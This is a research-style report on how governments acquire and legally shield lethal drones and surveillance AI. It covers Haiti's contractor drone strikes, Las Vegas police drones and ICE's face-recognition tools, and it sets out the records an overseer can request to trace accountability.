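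In Iran, protests over economic grievances began in late December 2025 and grew into a mass movement, with huge rallies on 8 January. The authorities largely shut down the internet that day, and security forces fired on the crowds. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces", including at least 221 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission found that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity.

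The death tolls differ more than tenfold. Iran's government gave the lowest, 3,117, and DW reported that the government described 2,427 of the dead as innocent people or members of the security forces. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) reported that the group had documented at least 3,428 killings and warned that the real number was much higher. In Sylhet Mirror's *Iran says 3,117 killed during protests*, the group's director suggested about 25,000, assuming that officials understated these deaths as much as they understate executions.

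HRANA, a rights group based in the United States, had confirmed at least 6,126 deaths by late January, according to Polskie Radio's *Reports put Iran protest death toll at thousands, possibly over 30,000* (2026). AFP's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* (2026) reported that HRANA was investigating more than 17,000 other deaths. Iran International, a Persian-language television channel outside the country, gave the highest figure, more than 36,500 for 8 and 9 January alone. Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* notes that the channel cited documents and sources. HRANA's count is the best-supported minimum, and the two highest figures are much less certain.

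No Iranian unit is publicly known to have refused. Individuals may have done so without anyone hearing of it, because of the internet blackout and because people who disobey have reason to keep quiet. But there were killings in every province, so the government found enough people willing to carry them out. It also has a second army, the Revolutionary Guards, so the regular army alone could not have stopped the crackdown.

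### What makes refusal likelier

A draft is not a reliable safeguard against military violence toward protesters, though *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* (Cebul and Grewal, 2022) argues that activists take conscription as a sign that soldiers will not shoot. *Divided loyalty* (Johnson and Margulies, 2025) examined more than 36,000 protest-day events in 168 countries from 1997 to 2015 and found no evidence that conscript armies were less likely to use violence. Governments with conscripts were more likely to send soldiers against protesters. Part of the explanation may be that governments choose which units to send.

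The evidence for shared identity is better. In the 40 cases, 17 dictators had chosen military leaders for ethnic, regional or similar ties, and 11 of their armies fired, compared with eight of the other 23. A diverse crowd gave little protection by itself, since 15 of the 19 armies that fired were facing one. Armies with troubling human-rights records also fired more often (14 of 25) than the rest (five of 15). Officers who have already committed crimes may fear prosecution under a new government. These are rough patterns from a small number of cases, and the causes overlap.

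Expectations about who will win can change within hours. GIGA researchers compared Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989, and found that dictators fell when they could no longer credibly promise generals rewards or threaten to punish them for defecting. A losing ruler's promises are worth little, so doubt about his survival spreads quickly. Autonomous weapons would keep firing for such a ruler as long as someone loyal controlled them.

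### Officials who refuse

Stephan and Chenoweth did not measure refusals by civil servants, though they suggest that such refusals helped to bring down some governments whose armies stayed loyal. Occupied Belgium offers an unusually clear comparison between officials who refused and officials who complied. Brussels and Antwerp had both already compiled registers of Jews when, in 1942, the German authorities told local councils to hand out yellow stars. The mayors of greater Brussels refused, and later largely kept their police out of the round-ups. Antwerp's council distributed the stars, and its police helped to arrest people. The occupiers deported about two-thirds of Antwerp's Jews and little more than a third of those in Brussels. The cities differed in other ways, so refusal does not explain the whole gap.

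Most refusals by officials are smaller. A caseworker who knows a claimant can phone the employer when an income figure looks wrong, accept a late form because the claimant was in hospital, leave a doubtful penalty at the bottom of the pile, or warn an ombudsman. Software that holds only a yearly income figure can do none of this. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Australia, saw that Robodebt was billing people for debts they did not owe, and in 2017 she told the head of her department. But she could no longer stop the error herself, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

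Discretion also lets an official mistreat people he dislikes, and software that applies one rule to everyone could prevent some of that. A ministry could keep much of the protection that discretion provides by letting caseworkers cancel or postpone penalties, but not impose any that the rules do not support.

### The case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the opposing case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He began with the conduct of human soldiers. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

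A robot does not panic, avenge a friend or loot a house. It also does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier at a checkpoint would shoot at a car that fails to stop. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the laws of war as programmed into it. He also suggested that robots could record and report abuses by the soldiers beside them. He expected robots to be imperfect but to kill fewer civilians unlawfully than people do, and he later supported a moratorium until they could.

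Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in 2013 that a ban on autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths if the weapons proved better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants. The same reasoning extends to the police, who often justify a shooting by saying they feared for their lives, which nobody could say of a drone.

The history of refusals also supports this side. Human soldiers carried out the massacres in Beijing, Syria and Iran, and some of the men who refused elsewhere had bloody records. If refusal rarely saves anyone, a country loses little by giving it up.

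Malinowski answered that an unscrupulous government could turn the ethical software off. This is the main weakness in Arkin's proposal, because the state that owns the robot also writes its rules and can rewrite them. Good records aren't guaranteed either, since the quadcopters near Bakhmut sent back no video.

### What evidence would decide

To weigh the two views, an overseer has to compare the unordered killings that machines might prevent with the ordered killings that refusal might prevent. Suppose a government has a 1% chance each year of ordering a massacre of 5,000 people, and its forces would refuse half the time. These numbers are invented, though half is close to the share of armies that turned against the dictator in the 40 cases. Refusal would save 0.01 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 25 lives a year on average, so obedient machines would have to prevent more than 25 other deaths a year to be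 the safer choice.

But a ruler who knows that nobody will refuse may give the order more readily. If the yearly chance doubles to 2%, ordered massacres by machines kill 100 people a year on average, against 25 with human forces. The machines would then have to prevent more than 75 other deaths. Better evidence could replace these guesses:

| Evidence | Supports keeping people | Supports machines |
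|---|---|---|
| Inquiry files on the force's past killings | Most deaths followed orders | Most deaths came from panic, revenge or indiscipline |
| Dated records of defections | Units refused while the government still looked secure | Units refused only once it was clearly falling |
| Archives and court-martial files | Leaders dropped orders because they expected refusal | Leaders quickly found willing replacements |
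| A comparison of piloted and autonomous drones under the same rules, with outsiders counting the dead | Autonomous drones harm as many civilians, or more | Autonomous drones harm clearly fewer |
| Access records for the weapon's software | The government can change the limits alone | An independent body must approve any change |

*Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that may help researchers establish when forces became disloyal. A regime's archives usually open only after it has fallen, but a domestic overseer with inspection powers can ask for inquiry files and software access records now, before the government replaces the people who might refuse.

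## Trace how the system was acquired

A legislature can stop a system most easily before the government has paid for it, while a budget committee can still refuse the money. But many systems reach the police or the army without a vote, often lawfully. Seven routes are common, and each should leave documents that show who agreed to it.

| Route | How it avoids a vote | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
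| Emergency decree | The executive writes both the rule and the budget | The decree, its legal basis and expiry date, and the budget line that paid |
| Unit outside the normal chain of command | Police or army inspectors have no clear authority over it | The founding order, the list of members and the rules on using force |
| Contractor | The state buys a service, so no weapon appears in its inventory | The full contract with annexes, the invoices and any export licence |
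| Donation | The agency spends no public money | The deed of gift, the minutes accepting it and the donor's shareholdings |
| Pilot scheme | An official can approve a small, temporary trial | The end date, the evaluation, and the test of success as written before the trial |
| Import | A foreign state supplies it as aid, on credit or with visiting troops | The end-user certificate (the buyer's signed statement of who will use it and for what) and the loan agreement |
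| Reuse of a civil database | The state already holds the data | The data-sharing agreement and the privacy assessment |

Pilot schemes are easy to overlook because they look provisional. London's Metropolitan Police tried live face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019 and adopted it in January 2020, though Parliament had passed no law specifically about it. An overseer needs the criteria for success that were set before the trial, because a force that chooses them afterwards can call almost any result a success.

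If an agency cannot produce a unit's founding order, the unit may have no legal basis. Somebody must still have paid for its batteries and salaries, so the next place to look is the treasury's payment records.

### Haiti's task force

The Haitian government combined several of these routes. In March 2025 the prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, created a task force that attacks gangs with explosive drones, with the help of foreign military contractors. The UN Panel of Experts on Haiti's *Final report* (2025) described poor coordination between the task force and the police, and tension between the prime minister and the police leadership. The government replaced the police chief that August. According to the Associated Press, the task force works outside police oversight. The Panel's *Interim report* (2026) noted that the task force includes police and army officers. Police inspectors might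 therefore claim some authority over those officers, but would find it much harder to claim any over the contractors.

Haiti has had no sitting parliament since January 2023, so no legislature could object. The Council of Ministers, led by Fils-Aimé, has held full executive power since February 2026. The newspaper Le Nouvelliste (2026) reported that the council adopted the 2026–27 budget without the opinion of the national audit court.

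The contractors work for Vectus Global, run by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that the US ambassador confirmed a contract for quadcopter drones and "experienced fighters". American law treats military assistance to a foreign government as an export, and the State Department gave Vectus a licence. The licence gives Washington some control over the company. It also means American officials may hold a fuller description of the work than any Haitian judge has seen.

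Even the length of the contract is in doubt. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026) reports a one-year contract for nearly 200 personnel. But Prince told Reuters that he had signed a ten-year deal that included help collecting taxes, according to CounterVortex's *US mercenaries to fight gangs in Haiti*. There may be two agreements, or one that changed. The contract's text would settle this, and it should also show who chooses targets, who keeps the drones' video and who compensates a bystander's family.

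The drones are remotely piloted, so every strike should have a pilot who saw the target, and probably a recording. Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026), reported from Port-au-Prince, identifies them as first-person-view (FPV) drones similar to those used in Ukraine. The UN experts call them loitering munitions, but that term also covers autonomous weapons such as the Harpy, so the label alone is not evidence of autonomy.

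The separate chain of command has endangered aid workers. Aid organisations told the UN experts that they had warned the police where their staff were, and some had supplied GPS coordinates. Explosive drones still struck near aid workers because the various forces did not coordinate.

Investigations have the same problem. The UN Secretary-General's *United Nations Integrated Office in Haiti* (2026) reports that UN staff referred 125 cases of alleged summary execution by police officers to the police inspectorate in 2025, and that the inspectorate had completed its investigations in 22 of them by mid-2026. Progress is slow, but the inspectorate is responsible for these cases. For deaths in operations by the security forces and the military company, the UN's office in Haiti, BINUH, had no information that the authorities had opened any investigation when it wrote its *Quarterly Report on the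 Human Rights Situation in Haiti* for the last three months of 2025. The government inaugurated two special judicial units in May 2026, one of them for mass crimes, but three months later BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) was still urging the authorities to start the units' first investigations.

Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. Both answers should be in the founding order and the contract.

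### How many people the drones killed

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. At least 60 of them, 43 adults and 17 children, were reportedly not gang members. The operations also injured 738 people, at least 49 of whom were reportedly not gang members. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) reprints these findings alongside the UN's.

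Human Rights Watch (2026) compiled the total from attacks reported by organisations working in Haiti, and its map of the operations covers only the department around the capital. Its researchers spoke to doctors and bereaved relatives about individual strikes and studied videos from social media. IntelliNews reports that they established where four videos were filmed. This is good evidence that the strikes happened and that bystanders died in some of them, but it is not enough to establish who each of the 1,243 people was.

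The UN human rights office also counted 60 people killed and 49 injured who were not in the gangs, for a period that ended six days earlier. It split the dead differently, into 47 adults and 13 children, and included casualties from helicopter gunfire. Independent counts would be unlikely to match so closely, so the two probably share data, and an overseer should not treat one as confirmation of the other.

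The count of 60 dead who were not gang members, about 5% of the total, is a minimum. Nobody reported the other 1,183 as outsiders, but that does not establish that each belonged to a gang. If one in ten of them did not, the number of dead outsiders would be about 178, or 14%. Witnesses in gang territory may be afraid to speak, and an explosion can leave remains that are hard to identify. BINUH also acknowledges that it lacks the field staff to establish the ages of young victims, so the number of children could be higher.

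BINUH's figures for October to December 2025 point to the same uncertainty. Ground operations killed or injured 789 people, of whom 147 (19%) were not gang members. Subtracting these casualties from the total for all security operations leaves 590 casualties of drones and helicopters, of whom 32 (5%) were not gang members. Drone pilots may choose targets more accurately than police officers in a firefight, but investigators may also presume that anyone who dies beside a gang's house belonged to the gang. Recordings of the strikes could help to distinguish between these explanations.

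Accounts differ widely on how many people died when drones hit a gang's party in Simon Pelé, a neighbourhood of Haiti's capital, on 20 September 2025. Human Rights Watch found that ten people outside the gang died, nine of them children aged between three and twelve, according to News Americas Now's *Is Haiti Becoming The Caribbean’s First Drone War Zone?* (2026). The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières counted 13 dead, including three children. The Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime, reported 15 civilians killed, eight of them children, and dated the strike three days later. The UN human rights office mentions four children. Because investigators disagree even about the campaign's best-known strike, their totals for the others need wide margins of error.

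| Period | People outside gangs hit from the air | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 60 killed, 49 injured | UN human rights office |
| October to December 2025 | 19 killed, 13 injured | BINUH |
| January to March 2026 | 69 victims, including five children | BINUH |
| April to June 2026 | 9 killed or injured, including six children | BINUH |

The first row overlaps with the next two, so adding them up would double-count. Copying figures also creates errors. Small Wars Journal's commentary attributes 69 victims to one attack on a gang leader's home, but the BINUH statement it reprints gives 69 as the total for all drone strikes over three months of early 2026.

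Human Rights Watch's count ends in January 2026, but the strikes continued. In its December report, Il Post estimated that the strikes had killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Relatives and gang members told its reporter that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have a reason to exaggerate, but the figure is possible, given how little anyone knows about the other 1,183. Il Post also reported that strikes had recently slowed because gangs had left some of the central neighbourhoods the drones used to hit most often.

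Il Post calculated that each drone had killed about eight people, while a similar drone in Ukraine usually kills one. The data show nearly nine deaths per operation, but one operation can involve several drones, so the figure per drone is probably lower. Still, the deadliest operation killed 57 people, according to AP. In a crowded district, a death toll that high would be hard to reconcile with aiming carefully at individuals.

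Under the law-enforcement standard, belonging to a gang does not by itself make a person a lawful target, so the share of gang members among the dead matters less in law than it does in the debate over the strikes. Human Rights Watch reviewed videos of drones hitting people who did not appear to be doing anything violent. In October 2025, the UN's human rights chief called the strikes disproportionate and probably unlawful (Morland, 2026, *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians*).

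### The government's case

When the campaign began, the Haitian state was losing control of its capital. Small Wars Journal cites a UN estimate from July 2025 that gangs controlled about 90% of Port-au-Prince. The gangs massacred residents, raped women and girls, and recruited children. The police had too few officers to retake the gangs' districts, and the international force meant to help them was also understaffed. A government in that position can argue that waiting for a properly supervised police force would have led to more deaths than the drones did.

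It can also point to results. According to BINUH, gangs did not expand their control of the capital in the last quarter of 2025. But in March 2026 the UN experts found that the security forces had not fully retaken any gang territory and that the main gang leaders were at large. By July, the Secretary-General reported that police operations had driven gangs from some strategic places in Port-au-Prince and neighbouring Delmas, though he called the gains "partial and fragile". Le Nouvelliste's *Le rapport explosif des experts de l’ONU sur Haïti* (2026) quotes the experts' latest report as finding that operations since December 2025 had helped contain the gangs. Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) reports that in November the UN's envoy spoke of "recently liberated areas".

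A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police capture a mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, south of the capital. Gangs had killed 164 civilians in that area in July and August. He agreed with resignation that the drones also did some good, but he doubted that the police had enough people to hold the districts they had recently taken.

Deaths have fallen too. BINUH recorded 1,642 people killed nationwide in the first quarter of 2026 and 1,408 in the second, and Le Nouvelliste's *Sécurité : 1 167 morts et 459 blessés recensés* (2026) reports its figure of 1,167 for the third. But the totals include people the security forces killed, so fewer strikes would lower them even if the gangs were as violent as before. Ground police, self-defence groups and later a new international force were also fighting the gangs, and nobody has separated their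 effects from those of the drones.

The UN experts found that the gangs used the harm from drone strikes to strengthen their hold on residents, for example by helping with funerals, and recruited more children to replace their losses. Gang leaders moved to Carrefour, one of the most crowded parts of the capital.

The drones have also killed people on the government's side. One exploded by accident at a police base in August 2025 and killed two officers, according to Reuters (2026). Salvadoran troops who arrived at the end of October 2026 brought their own explosive drones, and Il Post reports that three of the soldiers died while handling one. Haiti therefore now has a second, imported drone force, which an overseer who obtained only the Vectus contract would miss.

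The way the government acquired the drones weakens its best argument, which is necessity. An emergency can justify hiring contractors quickly, but it does not explain why, after 21 months, the public still cannot find out how long their contract runs.

### Donated drones in Las Vegas

Police in Las Vegas acquired much of their drone programme without a public vote, even though the city has a functioning police force, courts and a free press. The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department sends unarmed camera drones to emergency calls so officers know what to expect. The drones take off from rooftop docks, automatically or on an operator's command, and send live video to a command centre. The department flew them 345 times in May 2025 and 2,270 times in April 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Vegas police are filling the sky with camera-equipped drones*. The department expected 20,000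 flights in 2026, although twelve months at April's rate would be more than 27,000.

A foundation connected to Ben Horowitz, a billionaire venture capitalist, donated at least some of the drones. It gave them through Friends of Metro, a nonprofit that supports the police, so taxpayers did not fund them and residents had no say. The foundation also paid more than $2.4 million for a five-year subscription to software from the surveillance company Flock, which compiles records such as licence plates, credit scores and social media names. Horowitz has a stake, through his investment firm, in both Flock and Skydio, which makes the drones.

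A donor can sincerely want a safer city and also profit when other police forces copy it. The more practical problem is that when the subscription ends, the department will have to find public money or give up a tool its officers have used for five years. The first real budget vote may therefore come when refusal is hardest. A council could avoid this by voting on any gift with running costs as if it were a purchase.

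The second gap is in the warrant law. Nevada forbids police to fly drones over a home and its surroundings without a warrant, except in "exigent circumstances", which roughly means emergencies. The department applies that exception to its flights to emergency calls. Brent Skorup, a legal scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks the department is acting within the law, since most people who call 911 are in distress. He worries more that the flights could later be extended to matters such as building rules. Beryl Lipton, a researcher on police surveillance, says programmes like this make it hard to measure how often officers go too far.

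The police have a reasonable case for using drones. They say that a drone helped catch a man accused of stabbing his girlfriend, and that a thermal camera found a missing child. They also publish the time and path of each flight. An auditor could draw 200 flights at random from that log and compare each with the recording of the call that prompted it. The share of calls that described no emergency would indicate how far police had extended the exception beyond emergencies. The same check on the Haitian campaign would first require a list of flights.

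### Software for immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people, extended contracts and drew on databases that the government already had, so it did not need a donor.

ICE officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government records for a match. 404 Media, a technology news site, revealed the app to the public in June 2025. It later obtained an internal privacy document that said people could not decline a scan and that the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security named the supplier, the Japanese company NEC, in its yearly list of AI systems. WIRED reported that the list classed the app as high-impact and dated its first use to May 2025. ICE had not finished the impact assessment that federal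 guidance requires before such a system goes into use. By then officers had scanned people more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago.

Other software helps ICE choose cases. In April 2025, ICE agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help officers decide whom to deport first and to track people who leave on their own. It bought the system by changing an existing contract, without inviting other companies to bid. The file for such a change should contain a written justification, which is the document to request.

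In January 2026, 404 Media reported on a second Palantir tool, ELITE. According to its user guide, ELITE shows possible targets for deportation on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department, which oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Associated Press had reported in July 2025 that an agreement gave immigration officials access to the personal data of Medicaid's 79 million members. A federal judge blocked the sharing in 20 states that August, but in December allowed ICE to receive basic details such as addresses.

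People gave those addresses to get medical care, and Congress had funded the database for that purpose. The government didn't need to collect new data, so there was no obvious occasion for a vote. Officers still decide whom to arrest, so ELITE is formally a tool for choosing targets, but it becomes an automated decision system if they simply work through its map.

In Las Vegas, an overseer can count flights but has to trace the money through a charity's accounts. For ICE, federal contract records show the money, and a lawsuit made the number of scans public. The data-sharing agreement is the most useful document in the ICE case because it states what the agency may do with the records and can be suspended without cancelling any contract.

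### Who buys and who sells

The best evidence on why governments buy such systems comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news data on local protests and other unrest. Police bought more face-recognition software in the quarter after unrest in their area.

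The economists then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. They used changes in the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but which police can't control. Simply comparing protests before and after a purchase would have been misleading, because police buy when they expect trouble. Weather that normally led to more unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more face recognition. The companies that won these contracts later developed more software, for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

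The study takes its protest data from news reports, which censorship makes less complete, and secret contracts do not appear in public records. Areas that bought more software may also have strengthened their police in other ways. The weather method doesn't fully remove that problem, because the places may still differ even when the protests are comparable. The results also concern face recognition in one country with a large police force, so they cannot be applied to armed drones in Haiti.

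*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) tracks 1,636 export deals that reached 136 countries. Chinese companies accounted for 201 deals in face recognition and American companies for 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. Purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. This does not show that the imports caused the decline, because a government that is dismantling its courts may also be buying cameras. Counting deals also gives a small trial the same weight as a national network.

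Newer work suggests that the effect depends on the buyer. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter studied African governments that received technology from the Chinese company Huawei. They found that the technology increased digital repression in autocracies but found no such effect in democracies.

Democracies also often buy surveillance technology. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found AI surveillance in 51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Liberal democracies are richer on average, which probably explains part of the difference. Feldstein recorded only whether a country had the technology, not whether it abused it.

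The Chinese results suggest one inexpensive check. An overseer can compare the date of each purchase request with a calendar of protests, strikes and elections. If police requested face recognition a few weeks after a large demonstration, that justifies asking for the emails in which someone first proposed the purchase. The timing does not prove a political motive, since police also replace old equipment on a schedule.

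## Find which rules apply and which exemptions remove them

Once an overseer knows how a government acquired a system, the next task is to find out which rules govern its use. Many laws that seem to cover police or military software contain a national-security exemption, a clause that excludes military, intelligence or police use. The exemption is usually near the front of the law, in an article on "scope", while press coverage concentrates on the bans that follow.

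Drafters can accommodate security work through an exclusion or an exception. An exclusion removes an activity from the law, so no regulator or judge can ask under that law whether it was necessary. An exception keeps the activity inside the law and permits it on conditions that somebody can check. The European Convention on Human Rights treats surveillance as an exception. A government may invoke national security, but it has to persuade the court that the surveillance was necessary.

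An overseer should also read the definitions, which may be too narrow to cover the system, and the transitional provisions, which often exempt systems already in use.

### The European texts

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an exclusion and exceptions. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a contractor runs them. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, justifies this on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for lethal force.

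The exemption applies only to systems used "exclusively" for defence or national security. According to the same recital, the act applies if the police borrow the army's system, even temporarily. An overseer faced with a claimed exemption should therefore look for a single use outside those purposes, for example in shift logs or court files. But the act does not define national security, so a government can still argue that it includes watching a protest movement.

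The act covers police use of face recognition. Article 5 bans police from using it live in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in 16 listed types of serious crime. The drafters accepted that live scanning can make people feel constantly watched and deter them from demonstrating, but they thought these purposes outweighed that harm. The country must first pass its own law allowing the practice. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. The police must also notify the data-protection authority of each use, so an overseer can compare the authority's records with those of the police. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the act allows on looser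 conditions.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems, which include much police, border and welfare software. It gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems they already used. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the 2026 date by up to 16 months, so an overseer should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

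The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence". This exclusion comes from the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which keeps defence out of its work. The national-security exemption is weaker because a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. A government may still choose to apply the convention to these activities, and a legislature can ask why it has not. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. These rules apply only in countries that have ratified the convention.

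### Russia's biometric law and the Pentagon's directive

Russia's 2022 law on biometric data gathers the face images and voice recordings that companies collect into a state system. Its supporters presented it as a protection for citizens, partly because companies may not refuse service to people who withhold their data. But *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that the law's limits on handling, storing and sharing the data do not apply to intelligence, national security or law enforcement. The law therefore protects people more from companies than from the police, who have used Sfera, the Moscow metro's face-payment system, to find protesters.

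The Pentagon's rule about "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, whose stated aim is to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks. Because the directive is an internal order, it binds only the Department of Defense. It does not cover immigration agents, city police, or the CIA, which has killed people with drones for more than two decades.

The directive also has exemptions. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive everything except the legal review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided missiles, so it may not apply to an ordinary strike by a remotely piloted drone. The president ordered a revision in 2026, so an overseer needs the version that was in force on the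 day of the strike.

### Six systems in six countries

Sania and her co-authors asked whether the features that help governments escape control differ between democracies and autocracies. They compared Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States, police face-recognition vans in Britain, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud software SlimmeCheck, Israel's Lavender, the policing platform IJOP in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and Sfera. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea through purchase, testing and launch to its current state. At each stage they looked for features that supported any of six authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or arresting people pre-emptively.

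Democracies and autocracies both had gaps in regulation, police who used data from civilian services, and staff who skipped required checks. Large differences between types of regime had been expected but were not found.

IJOP and Sfera were the most centralised systems, in that the executive controls them and they draw on many databases. Few bodies inside the state can veto such a system, and security agencies often run them outside formal oversight. Flock's network was the most fragmented. Police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations each run their own cameras, so no one is clearly responsible for misuse of the network as a whole. Informal sharing between private camera owners and the police also helps federal agencies avoid state limits on licence-plate data. Officers must record why they search the database, but their reasons are often too vague to audit.

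For a centralised system, the most important documents for an overseer are therefore the exemption clause and the executive's founding order. For a network like Flock's, the overseer needs the sharing agreements and search logs of many separate owners.

The comparison is more useful for identifying mechanisms than for showing how common they are. It covers only six cases, with one or two for most types of regime, which is too few to establish that regime type makes no difference. Sania and colleagues used public material in English, most of which they examined in July and August 2025, and secrecy left large gaps. They looked only for features that enable repression and left those that prevent it for later work, so they may have missed the main advantage of democracies. Amsterdam scrapped SlimmeCheck after a series of bias audits, while Flock's cameras, the British vans, IJOP and Sfera were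 still expanding.

### Secret legal opinions

Anyone can read and criticise an exemption in a published law, but if the government relies on a secret legal opinion, a challenger does not know which argument to answer.

The American campaign against alleged drug boats depends on such an opinion. Since September 2025 the US military has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, mostly with drones. Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, set out the sequence of events in *Opinion & Order* (2026). On 25 July 2025 President Donald Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups designated as terrorists. On 5 August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered lethal strikes on suspected smuggling boats, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The first strike, on 2 September, killed people. The Justice Department's Office of Legal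 Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies generally treat as binding, issued its written opinion on the strikes three days later, though its lawyers may have given oral advice earlier.

Civil-liberties groups requested the memo in October 2025 and sued in December. The government had said it could not release the memo because of the implications for national security, according to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026). On 30 September 2026 Engelmayer ruled that the government had adopted the memo as its "working law". Agencies may not apply secret law while describing it as mere advice, so he rejected claims that the memo was protected as internal deliberation or as a lawyer's advice to a client.

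The government can still win if the memo counts as confidential advice to the president, but the memo may lose that protection if too many people outside the president's circle have read it. Engelmayer therefore ordered a list of everyone who had read it. The government replied that showing him the list, even privately, would violate the separation of powers. In October he called its arguments "baseless". The docket in ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* runs to 18 November 2026 and lists no decision on release. If the government loses on presidential advice, it can still argue that the memo is classified, which the September ruling did not decide.

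Some secrecy is reasonable, because presidents need frank advice and the memo may contain intelligence. But the government could black out the intelligence and publish the legal reasoning. Members of Congress have been able to read the memo since mid-November 2025, and one senator described it as "broad enough to authorize just about anything". But they cannot publish it, so voters and bereaved families have to rely on what members say about it. An overseer who cannot get an opinion like this can still ask for its date, its list of readers and the instructions that commanders based on it.

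### Crime as armed conflict

In early October 2025, the Trump administration declared in a memo that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, according to PBS. Under the law-enforcement standard, a coastguard would stop a suspected boat and arrest the crew. The "armed conflict" label replaces that standard with the looser one for armed conflict.

A government cannot create an armed conflict by announcing one. The usual test for a conflict with a non-state group, from a 1995 decision of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, requires prolonged armed violence between a state and an organised armed group. Some cartels are organised and armed, but carrying cocaine in a boat is not armed violence against the United States. The administration answers that the drugs kill Americans. CNN reported, in a story carried by the Texas television station KVIA, that the Justice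 Department's classified opinion equates cartels with terrorists and focuses on those deaths.

About 80,000 people died of overdoses in the United States in 2024, but these deaths result from the sale and use of drugs. If that counted as an armed attack, a government could treat almost any deadly trade as a war.

The label also protects the people who carry out the strikes. A Justice Department spokesperson told The Intercept (2025) that the strikes were consistent with the laws of armed conflict, so the orders were lawful and military personnel could not be prosecuted for following them. That conclusion holds only if there is an armed conflict, which is disputed.

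Even in a real armed conflict, some of the strikes would be open to challenge. The laws of war forbid attacks on shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. On 2 September 2025 a second strike killed two survivors of the first, and the White House later confirmed that an admiral had ordered it. Attackers must also distinguish fighters from civilians, and they will struggle to show they did if nobody had to identify the people on board. An overseer should ask for evidence, for each boat, that the people killed had a fighting role.

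### When no troops are at risk

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. According to CBS News, a president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. In an emergency, the president must report within 48 hours and end the operation within 60 days unless Congress consents. Either chamber can therefore force the operation to end by not approving it before the deadline.

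The resolution does not define "hostilities", but Just Security cites the legislative history as evidence that Congress meant the word broadly. According to the House committee's 1973 report, the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered "hostilities" somewhat broader. In 1975, government lawyers proposed a narrower definition that requires American units to be exchanging fire with enemy units. Under that definition, an attack on people who cannot shoot back may not count as hostilities.

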